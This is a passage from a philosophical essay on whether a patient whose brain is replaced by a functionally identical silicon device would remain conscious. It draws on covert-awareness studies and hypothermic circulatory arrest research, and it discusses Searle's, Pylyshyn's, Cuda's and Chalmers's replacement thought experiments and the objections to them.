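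It is unlikely that all the positive results were errors. Eleven patients had only an fMRI test, which these EEG errors don't affect. Hawkins also cites a study of unresponsive patients by Jan Claassen and colleagues. A year later, those who had followed commands covertly were more than four times as likely as the others to be able to look after themselves for at least eight hours a day. This would be hard to explain if the tests detected only noise.

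A patient who imagines tennis when asked, and keeps at it for several minutes, must have understood the request and remembered what to do. The studies therefore show that someone can use information without any visible response, but they do not directly show that the patient has experiences. Doctors infer this because people who can do such things normally have experiences, and because the patient has the same kind of brain as other people. In the standard case the brain is artificial, so doctors could use only the first reason.

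fMRI wouldn't work on a silicon device, which has no blood flow to measure, but engineers could record the state of every part directly. If they had recorded the patient's living brain while he imagined playing tennis, they could ask him to imagine it again after the operation and look for the corresponding pattern. Finding it would reveal a patient who understood them but couldn't move. It would not settle whether he had any experience, since a biological naturalist can accept that the pattern is there but still deny that anyone is imagining anything.

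### Awake during surgery and unable to remember it

Patients can be aware under anaesthesia and later forget it, so asking them after the operation misses any awareness they don't remember. *General Anesthesia* describes a more direct method, the isolated forearm technique. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before injecting the drug that paralyses the muscles. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so a patient who is aware can still squeeze their hand when the anaesthetist asks.

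In one study, about 5 per cent of patients responded just after the anaesthetist put a breathing tube into the windpipe, a figure the researchers thought was conservative. The rate was higher among younger patients. Some patients also have what anaesthetists call disconnected consciousness, which is experience without awareness of the surroundings, as in a dream. Patients seldom remember either kind of episode afterwards.

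The squeeze shows that a patient heard and understood a request, but it reveals little about what the experience was like. For the standard case, it matters that someone who says he felt nothing until he woke in the recovery room may have felt something and forgotten it. After a brain replacement, a patient might be conscious and frightened for an hour while the surgeons adjusted the device, and later sincerely report that the operation had passed in an instant.

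### Restarting a silent brain

In the standard case, the surgeons start a device that has been inactive until then. Heart surgeons regularly restart living brains that have been electrically silent, which suggests that a mind can begin again after a complete stop. These surgeons sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation to repair the aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart. They first cool the patient, often to below 20 °C, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. The procedure is called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest.

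Brain activity breaks down in stages as the brain cools. *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2001), a two-part study of 109 patients, found that an abnormal pattern of regularly repeating waves appeared in the EEG at an average of 29.6 °C. A table in a paper by Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew puts the average temperature for electrical silence at 17.8 °C. The second part of *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports that when surgeons rewarmed the patients, responses to test stimuli came back first, then bursts of activity with flat stretches between them, and then a continuous EEG, which was not simply the cooling sequence in reverse. The table gives an average temperature of 30.1 °C for the return of a continuous EEG.

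*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether patients experienced anything while their circulation was stopped. The researchers enrolled 36 people, whose lowest temperature averaged 19.7 °C. During the arrest, a tablet computer showed a picture, and headphones played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes. The researchers interviewed 35 of the patients, typically six days after surgery, once each could pass a short test of mental function.

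None of the 35 remembered the picture or the words. When asked to name the first three fruits they thought of, three patients named the right ones, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of unconscious learning. But apple, pear and banana are among the fruits people are most likely to name anyway, and the study had no comparison group that hadn't heard them. Only nine patients had usable EEG recordings. Six of the recordings were flat throughout the arrest, and three showed slow waves like those in deep sleep. All three of those patients had been electrically silent just before the blood stopped flowing. It would be odd for a cold brain to become active when it lost its blood supply, so the waves are at least as likely to be interference as brain activity.

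The recovery is better established than any experience during the arrest. These people lost most or all of the electrical activity that EEG can detect, and afterwards they woke, recognised where they were and answered questions. A person's memories and character must therefore be stored in the structure and chemistry of the cells, such as the strengths of the connections between them, and survive there without a continuous electrical signal. This makes the standard case look slightly easier. The device has to start in the right state, but the surgeons might not need to copy what every neuron was doing at a particular moment. They might be able to start it with the right connections but no activity, and let activity build up as it does in a warming brain.

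Some patients have neurological problems after the restart. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports that these were more likely in patients whose continuous EEG took longer to return. The American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023) reports a randomised trial that compared three temperature ranges in patients whose brains received some blood throughout the arrest. At four weeks, changes in cognitive test scores were similar after deep and milder cooling, but patients in all the groups had lost grey matter and had a thinner cortex.

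Recovery after circulatory arrest doesn't show whether a patient would wake with an artificial brain, because the same cells resume their work with the same chemistry and connections. Functionalists expect the patient to wake because the brain's organisation has survived, and biological naturalists expect it because the living tissue has survived, so the recovery doesn't favour either view. It is evidence against the idea that the interruption alone would prevent the patient from waking.

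### Seven possible outcomes

Seven outcomes are worth distinguishing once the device is running. The relevant comparison for a functional isomorph is what the patient's own brain would have done if the surgeons had left it in place and the anaesthetic had worn off.

| Outcome | What an observer would see | Could a functional isomorph be in this condition? |
|---|---|---|
| No activity | A still body, and a device whose parts do not change state | Only while the original brain would also have been silent |
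| Waking unchanged | An ordinary recovery | Yes |
| Altered or weaker experience | An ordinary recovery if the organisation is intact; otherwise complaints, or errors in tests of sight and hearing | Disputed |
| Normal behaviour without experience | An ordinary recovery | Disputed; this would be a case of absent qualia |
| Experience cut off from behaviour | An ordinary recovery, with a patient who appears to report that all is well | Only if beliefs can change while the organisation stays the same |
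| Experience with paralysis | A still body, but an active device | Only if the fault lies outside the device, for example in its connections to the nerves, or the original brain would have left him paralysed too |
| Amnesia, false memories or delusion | A patient who talks but gets facts wrong | Only if the original brain would have been in the same condition |

An observer could see the same ordinary recovery in four of these cases. The patient might be fully conscious, see red as a dull pink, have no experience, or hear himself speak without being able to control what he says. The other outcomes are easier to detect, but they mostly show whether the engineers did their work properly. If the body lies still because nothing is happening in the device, the engineers have failed to build a working brain, which is no evidence that silicon cannot support a mind.

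The first attempts, if anyone made them, would probably go wrong in mundane ways. Godfrey-Smith and Cao give good reasons to expect that a device would match a brain only roughly. With a rough match, the patient could never stir, have seizures, or wake with gaps in his sight and complain about them. Such complaints would be encouraging in one respect, because his reports of his condition would fit the faults in the device.

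To preserve the patient's memories, engineers would have to copy whatever stores them, and the copy would only be as recent as their last measurement of the living brain. If they measured it on Monday and operated on Friday, the patient might wake remembering nothing since Monday. Errors in copying could also give him false memories that felt the same as true ones, so he might need a relative to tell him that a childhood holiday he remembered in detail had never happened.

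Patients with living brains also wake with such errors. One man in the study by Ross and colleagues recalled a nurse trying three times to take blood from his left wrist, but she told him she hadn't. Another patient said that people had kept repeating the same things as if they would never stop, and that the rooms kept changing. Someone who woke with an artificial brain and told a story like this might simply be recovering from major surgery. Patients can even be wrong about their own experience, as when some people with brain damage insist that they can see although they are blind. But false memories and delusions are not evidence that nobody is conscious, because a person with a false belief is still thinking.

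### Searle's three versions

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle asks readers to imagine several of these outcomes from the patient's point of view. A patient is slowly going blind because his brain is deteriorating. In desperation, his doctors plug silicon chips into his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and his vision returns to normal. The deterioration continues, and the doctors keep adding chips until they have replaced the entire brain.

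In the first version, the patient has the same kinds of thoughts, experiences and memories as before, because the chips produce both the mental states and the behaviour that living tissue produced. Searle accepts that this is logically possible but calls it empirically absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He gives no argument for that judgement at this point. In a letter to The New York Review of Books about a different dispute with Searle, Chalmers wrote that there is no special absurdity in a trillion interacting chips being conscious, given that a trillion interacting neurons can be.

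In the second version, the patient's conscious experience shrinks as the chips go in, but his behaviour stays the same. He finds to his amazement that he no longer controls it. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind." Instead he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." His experience goes on shrinking until none is left, while to everyone else he still seems fine.

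The third version reverses the second. The patient's thoughts and feelings remain intact, but he gradually loses the ability to act on them and becomes totally paralysed. The chips keep his heart and breathing going. He hears the doctors say that he is obviously brain dead and that they might as well unplug the system, and he wants to shout that he is still conscious. Searle points out that this version does not need the chips, because cutting the motor nerves would have the same effect. He also mentions Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can leave people completely paralysed but fully conscious. Owen's patient is a closer match, because her doctors had classed her as unaware.

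Searle uses the three versions to argue that behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a mind. In the second there is eventually behaviour without consciousness, and in the third there is consciousness without behaviour. Paralysis shows that behaviour isn't necessary, because paralysed people have experiences. The claim that behaviour isn't sufficient rests entirely on what readers can imagine. That is enough for Searle's purpose, which is to refute philosophers who think that mind and behaviour are logically connected, but it leaves open what would happen to a real patient with chips in his head.

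Searle concludes that the chips in the second version reproduced only certain input-output functions and left out the conscious mental life. Daniel Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, replies that this doesn't follow and that Searle misdescribes what readers are imagining. While the patient's own experience dies away, a new consciousness might be taking over his body, using his name and recalling his memories. The sentence about the red object would then be a sincere report by someone else. Searle asks readers to imagine the case from the original patient's point of view, which makes it easy to forget that the chips might have one too.

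Dennett adds that the doctors could never distinguish the second version from the first, and that the patient, who would know, could never tell them. This is a fair complaint about Searle's method. A reader who imagines the case from the inside can learn what would be true of the trapped patient if there were one, but not whether there is one or how many minds are present.

### Room for new beliefs

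Chalmers argues that nobody could be trapped in this way if the chips preserved the brain's organisation. Searle's patient has several new mental states. He believes that he is going blind, he is amazed, and he wants to cry out. Chalmers asks where in the patient's head these states could be. Unless minds are independent of bodies, as a very strong form of dualism holds, a change in belief must involve some change in how the system works, even if it never affects behaviour. But a system with the same organisation works exactly as the original brain would have. The remaining neurons are in the same states that would have supported the patient's usual beliefs, and Searle is presumably not suggesting that the chips hold the new ones. The patient therefore could not form the belief "I can't see anything".

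Suppose that a biologist replaces cell C in the three-cell network described earlier with a relay, adding transducers so that it receives and sends the same signals at the same times. Cells A and B then go through exactly the same states as they would have with a living neighbour, so nothing in either of them could register that C is now a relay, let alone amount to alarm about it. The same would be true of replacing half the neurons in a brain, provided that each chip did exactly what its neuron would have done.

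Searle's second version doesn't include that condition. He supposes that the brain regions responsible for consciousness are deteriorating, while the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system. A device can do that without matching the brain part by part. If only cell A in the small network were connected to a muscle, a separate circuit could drive the muscle in the usual pattern while the cells did something quite different. Similarly, some of the patient's living tissue could stop receiving visual signals and form the belief that he was going blind, while the chips worked out what he would normally have said and sent the words to his mouth. The new belief would have a physical basis in the living tissue, so Chalmers's reply would not apply.

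The two philosophers are therefore describing different devices. Searle's trapped patient is possible if the chips preserve only the behaviour, but then he isn't a counterexample to organisational invariance, which concerns only isomorphs. Chalmers similarly sets aside the third version, in which the patient is paralysed, because a patient whose behaviour has changed does not have the same organisation as before. This is correct as a defence of the principle, but it doesn't rule out a patient waking paralysed because his surgeons installed something less than an isomorph.

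The reply also assumes that beliefs must show up in how a system functions. A biological naturalist could reject this and say that beliefs, like experiences, depend partly on what the system is made of. Chalmers answers that the connection between belief and matter would then be arbitrary, with the same organisation producing "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon. His answer is persuasive because the trapped patient has to compare what he sees now with what he saw yesterday, notice the difference, decide to speak, and remain frightened while his voice contradicts him. In a living brain, each of these steps would change the firing of many neurons, and some would leave a trace in memory, but none of those changes takes place in an isomorph.

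A more cautious opponent could say that a belief about an experience partly consists of that experience. On this view, the belief the patient expresses by saying "I see red" would change as the red faded, even though his neurons and chips kept to the same pattern. Or his beliefs might disappear along with his experiences. Chalmers's reply does not rule out either possibility, because neither requires the patient to think anything new. It does rule out the horror in Searle's story, in which the patient understands what is happening to him. If experience did fade in an isomorph, he could not notice it fading, and Chalmers argues separately that this is implausible too.

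The trapped patient is harder to explain in the standard case than in Searle's story, because no living tissue is left to support his separate thoughts. If he existed, the device itself would have to support him. One process in it would control the voice, while a second process, with no effect on anything the body did, formed the belief that something was terribly wrong. An engineer could build such a device by mistake or out of cruelty, and another engineer could look in the design for the second process, which a faithful copy of a healthy brain would not contain.

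### Pylyshyn's speaker

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar patient in 1980, twelve years before *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He did so in a comment published alongside an article by Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for intentionality, the property thoughts and words have of being about something. Chalmers lists Pylyshyn's case among the earlier discussions of replacing neurons.

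Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with integrated-circuit chips, each keeping the input-output function of the cell it replaced. He thought the person would, in all likelihood, go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. What listeners took for words would be, to the speaker, only noises that the circuits caused him to make.

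Pylyshyn wrote the passage as an objection to Searle, not as a prediction. It describes what he thought followed from tying meaning to specific materials, a view he called astonishing. He held that brain cells do not refer to things any more than water pipes do, so the material cannot be what gives words their meaning. He challenged Searle to name the level at which the right material mattered, whether cells, proteins or atoms, and said that something made of the wrong material could simulate the right one perfectly well.

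Searle answered that Pylyshyn had misstated his argument. He had not claimed to prove that chips could never have intentionality. He denied only that the right program was sufficient by itself, and he considered it an empirical question whether another substance, such as silicon, could duplicate the brain's relevant causal powers. Searle therefore did not have to predict meaningless speech, but his position still allowed for it, which Pylyshyn found hard to believe.

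Because each of Pylyshyn's chips does the work of one unit, his speaker is much closer to an isomorph than Searle's blind patient is, so Chalmers's reply applies directly to the speaker. If the speaker's words were just noises to him, he would hear his own voice without understanding it. That would surely bewilder him, but bewilderment would require a change in his organisation, and there has been none. If he experienced nothing, the sounds would not even be noises to him. The version of Pylyshyn's case that survives is one in which the speaker's words have lost their meaning but he feels no loss.

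It is hard to say what that loss would consist of. He would call his wife by name when she came in, point to her if asked whom he meant, and correct a visitor who confused her with her sister. People who think words get their meaning from such connections with the world will say that he still means his wife. Others think meaning requires conscious understanding, so for them the answer depends on whether he is conscious, and Pylyshyn's case raises the question of absent qualia again, this time about words instead of colours.

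## The argument from gradual replacement that the patient would wake unchanged

Five years after Pylyshyn's comment on Searle, Cuda (1985) used the same kind of operation to argue that the patient would stay conscious throughout. His patient, Fred, agrees to a series of operations. In the first, surgeons replace a single neuron with a homunculus, a tiny operator who knows a great deal about neurophysiology and carries a device that can read and change a neuron's state. With this device, he can follow what the missing neuron's neighbours are doing and affect them as it would have. Later operations replace more neurons in the same way, producing a series of patients from Fred₁ to Fredₙ. Cuda concludes that every one of them is fully conscious.

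Cuda addresses only physicalists, who think that the mind is entirely physical. A dualist could say that Fred's mind left his body during one of the operations, but a physicalist has to find something physical that made the difference. Among physicalists, Cuda addresses only those who reject functionalism because it attributes consciousness to things that they think lack it. Searle, for example, denies that a brain simulator made of water pipes would be conscious. A brain run by homunculi is at least as odd as one made of pipes, so if Fredₙ is conscious, oddness is a poor reason to deny that the pipe simulator is.

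Chalmers gives the best-known version of the argument, which uses silicon chips instead of the homunculi. It depends more on how well a conscious person knows his own experience than on how odd the materials are.

### The half-replaced man at the basketball game

Chalmers imagines his own neurons being replaced, but the story is easier to follow if we call the person Dave, as Mogensen does. Dave is at a basketball game. Fans are shouting all round him, the players wear bright red and yellow uniforms, he can smell junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave with a chip in place of each neuron, is at another game just like it, and cheers and complains exactly as Dave does. Anyone who thinks that chips cannot produce experience will say that Robot has no experiences.

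The argument supposes that this is right and then asks about the systems between Dave and Robot:

1. Robot has no experience. (This is the supposition that Chalmers wants to refute.)
2. A series of functional isomorphs runs from Dave to Robot, each with slightly more silicon and slightly less living tissue than the one before.
3. Dave's experience is vivid and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series vivid experience either vanishes at a single step or fades through intermediate stages.
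4. Vivid experience does not vanish at a single step, because that would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, a jump with no gradual process underneath it.
5. If experience fades, then some system in the series is a rational, conscious subject who is wrong about nearly all of his experience.
6. There are no such subjects.
7. So the supposition is false, and Robot has experience.

Joe is halfway along the series, with a brain that is half neurons and half chips. If experience fades, he might see a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and several shades that Dave can tell apart might look the same to him. He might hear the crowd as a distant rumble and feel the headache as a slight twinge. But Joe is Dave's isomorph, so he says that the uniforms are dazzling, sorts the shades as finely as Dave does and complains about the noise. If judging depends on how a system functions,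 he also judges that all this is true. Concentrating harder wouldn't help him, because he would still reach the same conclusions as Dave. Unlike Searle's trapped patient, he then wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong.

Experience often fades in ordinary life without anyone being mistaken in this way. Chalmers gives the examples of a person falling asleep and of the line of ancestors from people back to trilobites. In both, functioning declines along with experience. A drowsy spectator loses track of the score and doesn't believe he is wide awake. A dog sees fewer colours than a person and can also tell fewer apart. Joe's experience, by contrast, would have to lose distinctions that his eyes and brain still made.

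### Whether it is a heap paradox

An argument that moves from a man to a machine by tiny steps looks suspiciously like the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. The corresponding argument about brains would be that Dave is conscious and replacing one neuron never ends consciousness, so Robot is conscious too.

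Chalmers replies that he does not argue like this. The heap paradox works by ignoring the borderline cases between heaps and non-heaps, but he accepts that there could be a continuum between full experience and none. As Mogensen points out, he even seems to allow that replacing one neuron could turn a very faint experience into none. He rejects the middle of the series because Joe would be so badly wrong about himself, a problem that has no parallel in a dwindling heap. This answers the objection as it stands, but vagueness about what counts as a brain causes a different problem for the argument.

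### Vanishing at a single step

If experience stayed vivid until one particular neuron was replaced and then disappeared, no conscious person in the series would be mistaken about his own experience, as Joe is. Chalmers finds this sudden loss very hard to believe. Surgeons could switch a whole field of experience off and on by swapping the crucial neuron for its chip and back again. The point where this happened would be arbitrary, whether half the neurons were left or a quarter. If the surgeons replaced that neuron in smaller steps, the loss of everything Dave saw and heard would depend on a few molecules.

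The appeal to blinking is probably the weakest part of this case. Mogensen notes that some scientists think ordinary experience comes in separate frames, like a film, with gaps that nobody notices because nobody is conscious during them. If that is a serious hypothesis about healthy people, it is not absurd to suppose that a patient's experience could go off and on unnoticed.

The more important objection to a sudden loss of consciousness is that it would be discontinuous. Chalmers says that in every known fundamental law, one quantity depends continuously on another, and that gradual processes cannot combine to produce a real jump. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, offers two counterexamples. Light frees electrons from a metal only above a certain frequency, and although frequency varies continuously, an electron either leaves the metal or stays. Similarly,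 if someone cuts the rope holding up a vase fibre by fibre, the rope eventually gives way and the vase smashes.

Neither example shows how a vivid experience could suddenly stop. Light just above the threshold frequency frees electrons with almost no kinetic energy, and their maximum energy rises smoothly as the frequency increases. If consciousness followed a similar law, experience would be faint just past its threshold, so it would still fade before disappearing. The vase also moves gradually, passing through every height between the hook and the floor as it falls. But it does show that a final outcome can change abruptly even when every law involved is continuous, since a single fibre can determine whether the vase hangs for ever or ends up in pieces.

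Mogensen discusses a mathematical proposal along these lines by Sebastián and Martínez. They let H stand for how vivid a person's experience is and L for a quantity that rises and falls with the number of active neurons. They then imagine that vividness changes over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. One solution is always H = 0, which is unconsciousness. Another is H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2, which exists only while L is at least −¼. As L falls from 0 to −¼, this steady vividness declines from 1 to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the second solution disappears and vividness drops to zero.

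Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation of this kind. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way to zero, and that the equation alone doesn't determine how fast it falls. A slow fall would produce someone like Joe, but a fall lasting a tenth of a second would not, since failing to notice so brief a change is hardly bizarre. Even then, the patient would have a problem before the fall, because his experience would have lost nearly 30 per cent of its vividness without his noticing.

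Aides also asks why a principle about physical laws should apply to experience, given that Chalmers himself thinks nobody could predict experience from physics. Nobody has found a law connecting brains with experience, and the only reason to expect any such laws to be continuous is that physical laws are. That makes a sudden disappearance of experience unlikely, but not absurd. Its defenders would still have to explain why experience depends on the number of living neurons when chips are doing the same work.

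### Whether a rational man could be so wrong

Patients with Anton syndrome are blind from damage to the visual cortex but insist that they can see. They seem to be mistaken about whether they have any visual experience at all, which is a bigger error than mistaking pink for red. If so, the size of Joe's error does not make it impossible.

Chalmers answers that people who deny their blindness are not fully rational. People whose illness has impaired how they form beliefs may believe anything, including that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Such patients also confabulate, inventing explanations for their mistakes. Joe, by contrast, is sensible in conversation, draws the right conclusions from what he believes, and has no psychiatric disorder distorting his thinking. Chalmers claims only that nobody whose reasoning is intact could be as wrong as Joe.

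Known errors of this kind also tend to show up in tests. A blind man who says he can see cannot count the fingers a doctor holds up, whereas Joe would count them correctly. *WHAT IS A MIND?* describes nearly the reverse condition, in which a lesion stops signals from the visual cortex reaching the speech centre. The patient may honestly say that he is blind while still using sight to move about and handle things. There, too, the mismatch between his words and his actions reveals the broken connection. Joe has no broken connection and no test would expose him, so neither condition is an example of what supposedly happens to him. Mogensen nevertheless thinks Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed loss is so much harder to believe in than Anton syndrome, which everyone accepts as real.

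Chalmers answers that Joe's brain is working properly, but the philosopher Ned Block disputes this. According to Mogensen, Block suggested in a 2023 book that, on one natural reading, Joe does have a disorder, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are malfunctioning completely. Chalmers says that those processes work as well as Dave's, since Joe is Dave's functional isomorph. Block replies that this begs the question. It assumes that a mind is healthy whenever its functional organisation is, when the dispute is about whether anything else matters. Even Speaks, who presents the argument sympathetically, calls Joe a fully rational subject only "in one sense at least".

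A car's fuel gauge shows why both descriptions seem right. If a faulty sensor signals "full" when the tank is empty, the gauge still works, because it responds correctly to the signal it receives, but the driver would say that something was wrong with the car. Chalmers calls Joe rational because Joe's judgements respond correctly to the signals that reach them, whereas Block considers whether those judgements match the experience they are about.

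Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, describes a brain that would work like the car. He deliberately simplifies by placing introspection in a module near the front of the brain, which receives its input from the visual cortex at the back. If the back of the brain changed so that experience there was very different but the signals to the front stayed the same, introspection would miss the difference, which he does not find absurd. Schwitzgebel directs the example at Chalmers's related argument about switching between living and artificial circuits, but it would also apply to Joe if his chips were at the back of his head.

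The example requires visual experience to occur in one part of the brain and introspection in another. Some scientists accept something close to this. Mogensen explains that, on the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory, activity within small regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, even if the rest of the brain has no access to it. If Lamme is right, even healthy people's judgements about their experience could fail to match it. If visual experience involves activity across the whole brain, including the parts that produce judgements, it is harder to see how the front of the brain could be unaffected while the experience changed.

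Chalmers supports his premise by observing that conscious beings in every familiar case can generally judge their own experience accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. But all those beings have brains made entirely of living cells. A biological naturalist can explain their accuracy by saying that the cells both produce the experience and do the processing that leads to the judgement, so the two normally agree. On this view, the agreement should fail when something else does the processing, and nobody has observed such a case. The observation therefore supports Chalmers's premise less than it seems to. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, but he wouldn't be surprised if someone found one, since something bizarre is plainly going on in Joe's case.

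### Less of the same experience

Joe would not be wrong about anything if his experience were as vivid as Dave's but there were less of it. Bostrom (2006) makes sense of this idea in *Quantity of experience*, starting with a duplicated brain. He argues that two brains in identical states have two exactly similar experiences rather than sharing one, so there is more experience, just as there is more pain when two people have a headache than when one does. He also argues that a system with unreliable parts, or one that computes partly in parallel, can have a fractional number of such experiences.

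In the basketball game, this would mean that Joe sees the same bright red as Dave but has, say, half as much of the experience. Mogensen replies that we also need to know what happens at the end of the series. If every reduction in quantity, including the last, leaves the quality unchanged, then Robot is conscious and Chalmers is right. If the quality stays the same until the final step and the experience then disappears, it has disappeared suddenly, which Chalmers rejects and Bostrom does not defend.

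This reply may be too hasty. If someone pours away a glass of wine a drop at a time, the remaining wine stays at full strength until the last drop is gone. The change from full-strength wine to none breaks no law of nature, because the quantity has been falling smoothly. If the quantity of experience fell in the same way, replacing the last neuron would remove only a minute amount of it.

The difficulty is explaining why replacing neurons would reduce the quantity of experience. Bostrom derives fractional quantities from features of computation, such as parts that sometimes fail, but Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced and work in parallel as the neurons did. An opponent of machine consciousness would have to add that silicon contributes less experience than living tissue, which is the point in dispute.

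### Mogensen's answer from vagueness

Mogensen argues that someone who thinks experience needs living brain tissue doesn't have to choose between vanishing and fading. They can say instead that, for part of the series, it is indeterminate whether there is any experience. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without altering its shape. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle. But it is never indeterminate whether there is a bronze of somebody else, and the statue doesn't gradually look less like Aristotle.

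To apply this to Dave, Mogensen assumes that an experience is a kind of brain activity, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity linking neurons across his whole brain. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the form of the activity, so the pattern stays the same. But it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of brain activity. The term "brain" has no exact boundary, so halfway along the series there may be no fact about whether Joe has a brain.

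At every stage, then, the patient either has exactly Dave's experience, or it is indeterminate whether he has it, or he has no experience. He never sees a tepid pink, because that would be a different experience and would need a different pattern. So Joe is not determinately a conscious man with false beliefs about his experience, as the argument requires him to be.

If statements can be more or less true, the truth of the statement that the patient has Dave's experience can still decline gradually. Suppose there were only three reasonable definitions of "brain", requiring that at least 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the parts be living neurons. A patient with 60 per cent would have a brain by two of these definitions. At 40 per cent he would have one by only one of them, so the statement would be less true. With many more definitions, its truth would decline in very small steps, while the experience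 it described stayed as bright as ever.

Joe will insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen does not think this is a problem. Anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already accepts that Robot will wrongly insist on the same thing. Chalmers's principle is about the judgements of conscious beings, and Joe is neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. No one has observed how well such beings judge their own condition, because there are no uncontroversial examples of them.

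Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think there cannot be borderline cases of consciousness. They would say that there either is or isn't something it is like to be Joe. An indeterminate headache is hard to imagine, because people who try tend to imagine a faint headache, which is a determinate experience. Mogensen answers that explicit arguments against borderline consciousness are few and face serious objections. Life developed by small steps from single cells to human beings, and it is hard to believe that the first conscious animal had a parent that was not conscious at all. He also thinks that ruling out borderline cases comes close to begging the question here, because brain activity has borderline cases, and consciousness will have them too if it is a kind of brain activity.

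The logic of vagueness raises a further problem. Each of the three definitions above sets an exact point at which the patient stops having a brain. So on every definition some single replacement ends a vivid experience, though it is not the same replacement on all three. Philosophers called epistemicists think that vague words have one exact boundary that nobody can discover, so on their view experience really would disappear at a single step. Mogensen therefore also needs to show that sudden disappearance is less strange than Chalmers makes it seem.

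He does this by imagining that he writes the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time until he leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but as long as the sentence is legible, it describes bright yellow socks, not paler ones. The vehicle (the thing that represents the socks) fades, but its content (what it represents) doesn't. Mogensen suggests that the vehicle of Dave's experience could deteriorate in the same way, with the uniforms appearing bright red until nothing appears at all.

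He can also explain why Joe would not notice. Someone who tries to attend to his experience of a blue sky ends up attending to the blue of the sky, and has difficulty finding a further mental item that represents it. If people mostly know their experience through its content, they will not detect a change in the vehicle alone. Joe believes he is seeing bright red uniforms, and his experience does represent bright red uniforms, so he is not the badly deluded subject that Chalmers describes.

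The pencil analogy shows that something can keep its full content until it stops existing. It is less convincing as a model of the operation, because a faint pencil line has less graphite in it, whereas the signals in Joe's head are as strong as before. Replacing neurons with chips is more like going over the pencil in ink, one letter at a time. At the end no pencilled sentence is left, but anyone can still read about Teru's socks, just as the statue still represents Aristotle when all the bronze has gone. To say that the content has gone, one must already believe that only the original material can carry it. Mogensen can accept this, since he is defending the biological view against an objection, not trying to prove it.

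### Replacing only the visual neurons

The answer from vagueness seems to work best if surgeons replace neurons at random. Suppose instead that they start with the neurons that encode visual information, and that Joe is the patient once they have replaced all of these and no others. If experience is brain activity, it seems that Joe can still hear the crowd, smell the food and feel the headache, but can no longer see anything. He would then be determinately conscious and would wrongly believe that he was watching a colourful game. Mogensen acknowledges that this would make Chalmers's argument as strong as before.

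He avoids this result by assuming what he calls neural holism. On this assumption, the activity that encodes the noise of the crowd is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern that combines all the information into a coherent whole. Joe's brain-wide pattern still includes the information from his eyes, although chips now carry that part of it. If the whole pattern counts as brain activity, he has all of Dave's experience, including the colours. If it doesn't, he has no experience, not even the headache. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any experience.

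Neural holism does not imply that people who go blind from damage to the visual cortex lose their other experiences. Their brains still produce a coherent pattern in living tissue, but one without visual information, so they hear and feel as before. Joe's pattern contains visual information, and the only doubt is whether the pattern is brain activity.

Mogensen derives his assumption from phenomenal holism, the more general view that a sound or a pain is conscious only because it belongs to the person's whole experience at that moment. This would explain why Dave has one experience of a noisy, colourful game and a headache, rather than three separate ones. It also fits the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available across many regions at once. Chalmers has defended phenomenal holism in work with Tim Bayne, though with some later reservations, so it is awkward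 for him to reject Mogensen's answer.

In a 2024 version of his paper, Mogensen called his reliance on holism the answer's greatest weakness. He was confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but went back and forth on whether he found this holism believable. In the published version of 2025, he explains that opponents can hardly deny that consciousness is vague without assuming that biological theories are false, but they can deny holism without assuming this. Some biological theorists deny holism too. Mogensen describes Block as arguably the most prominent of them, and Block favours a theory like Lamme's, on which small regions of the brain can have their own experiences. So some of the theorists who most need an answer to the gradual replacement argument may be unable to use Mogensen's.

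But denying holism for Lamme's reasons would not help Chalmers. If a small region at the back of the brain can produce an experience by itself, the person may be unable to introspect it, and it becomes easier to believe that Joe could be mistaken about his own experience. Chalmers's defenders therefore need a reason to reject holism that still lets people judge their own experience reliably. Mogensen accepts that there may be one and mentions the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, who argues that separate experiences are compatible with a brain-wide theory of consciousness.

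Holism also has strange consequences for a biological view of the mind. Suppose the visual chips make up such a small share of Joe's brain that the whole clearly still counts as a brain. Joe then sees bright red with a visual cortex made entirely of silicon. If a chip can replace a neuron in a vivid experience of red whenever enough living neurons surround it, it is hard to see what special power the neuron had. Whether Joe has a headache might also depend on replacements in a part of his brain that has nothing to do with pain. Someone who thinks a brain is just whatever has enough living tissue can accept both results, but they are much harder to accept for someone who thinks, as Searle does, that neurons have causal powers that chips probably lack.

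### From the series to the standard case

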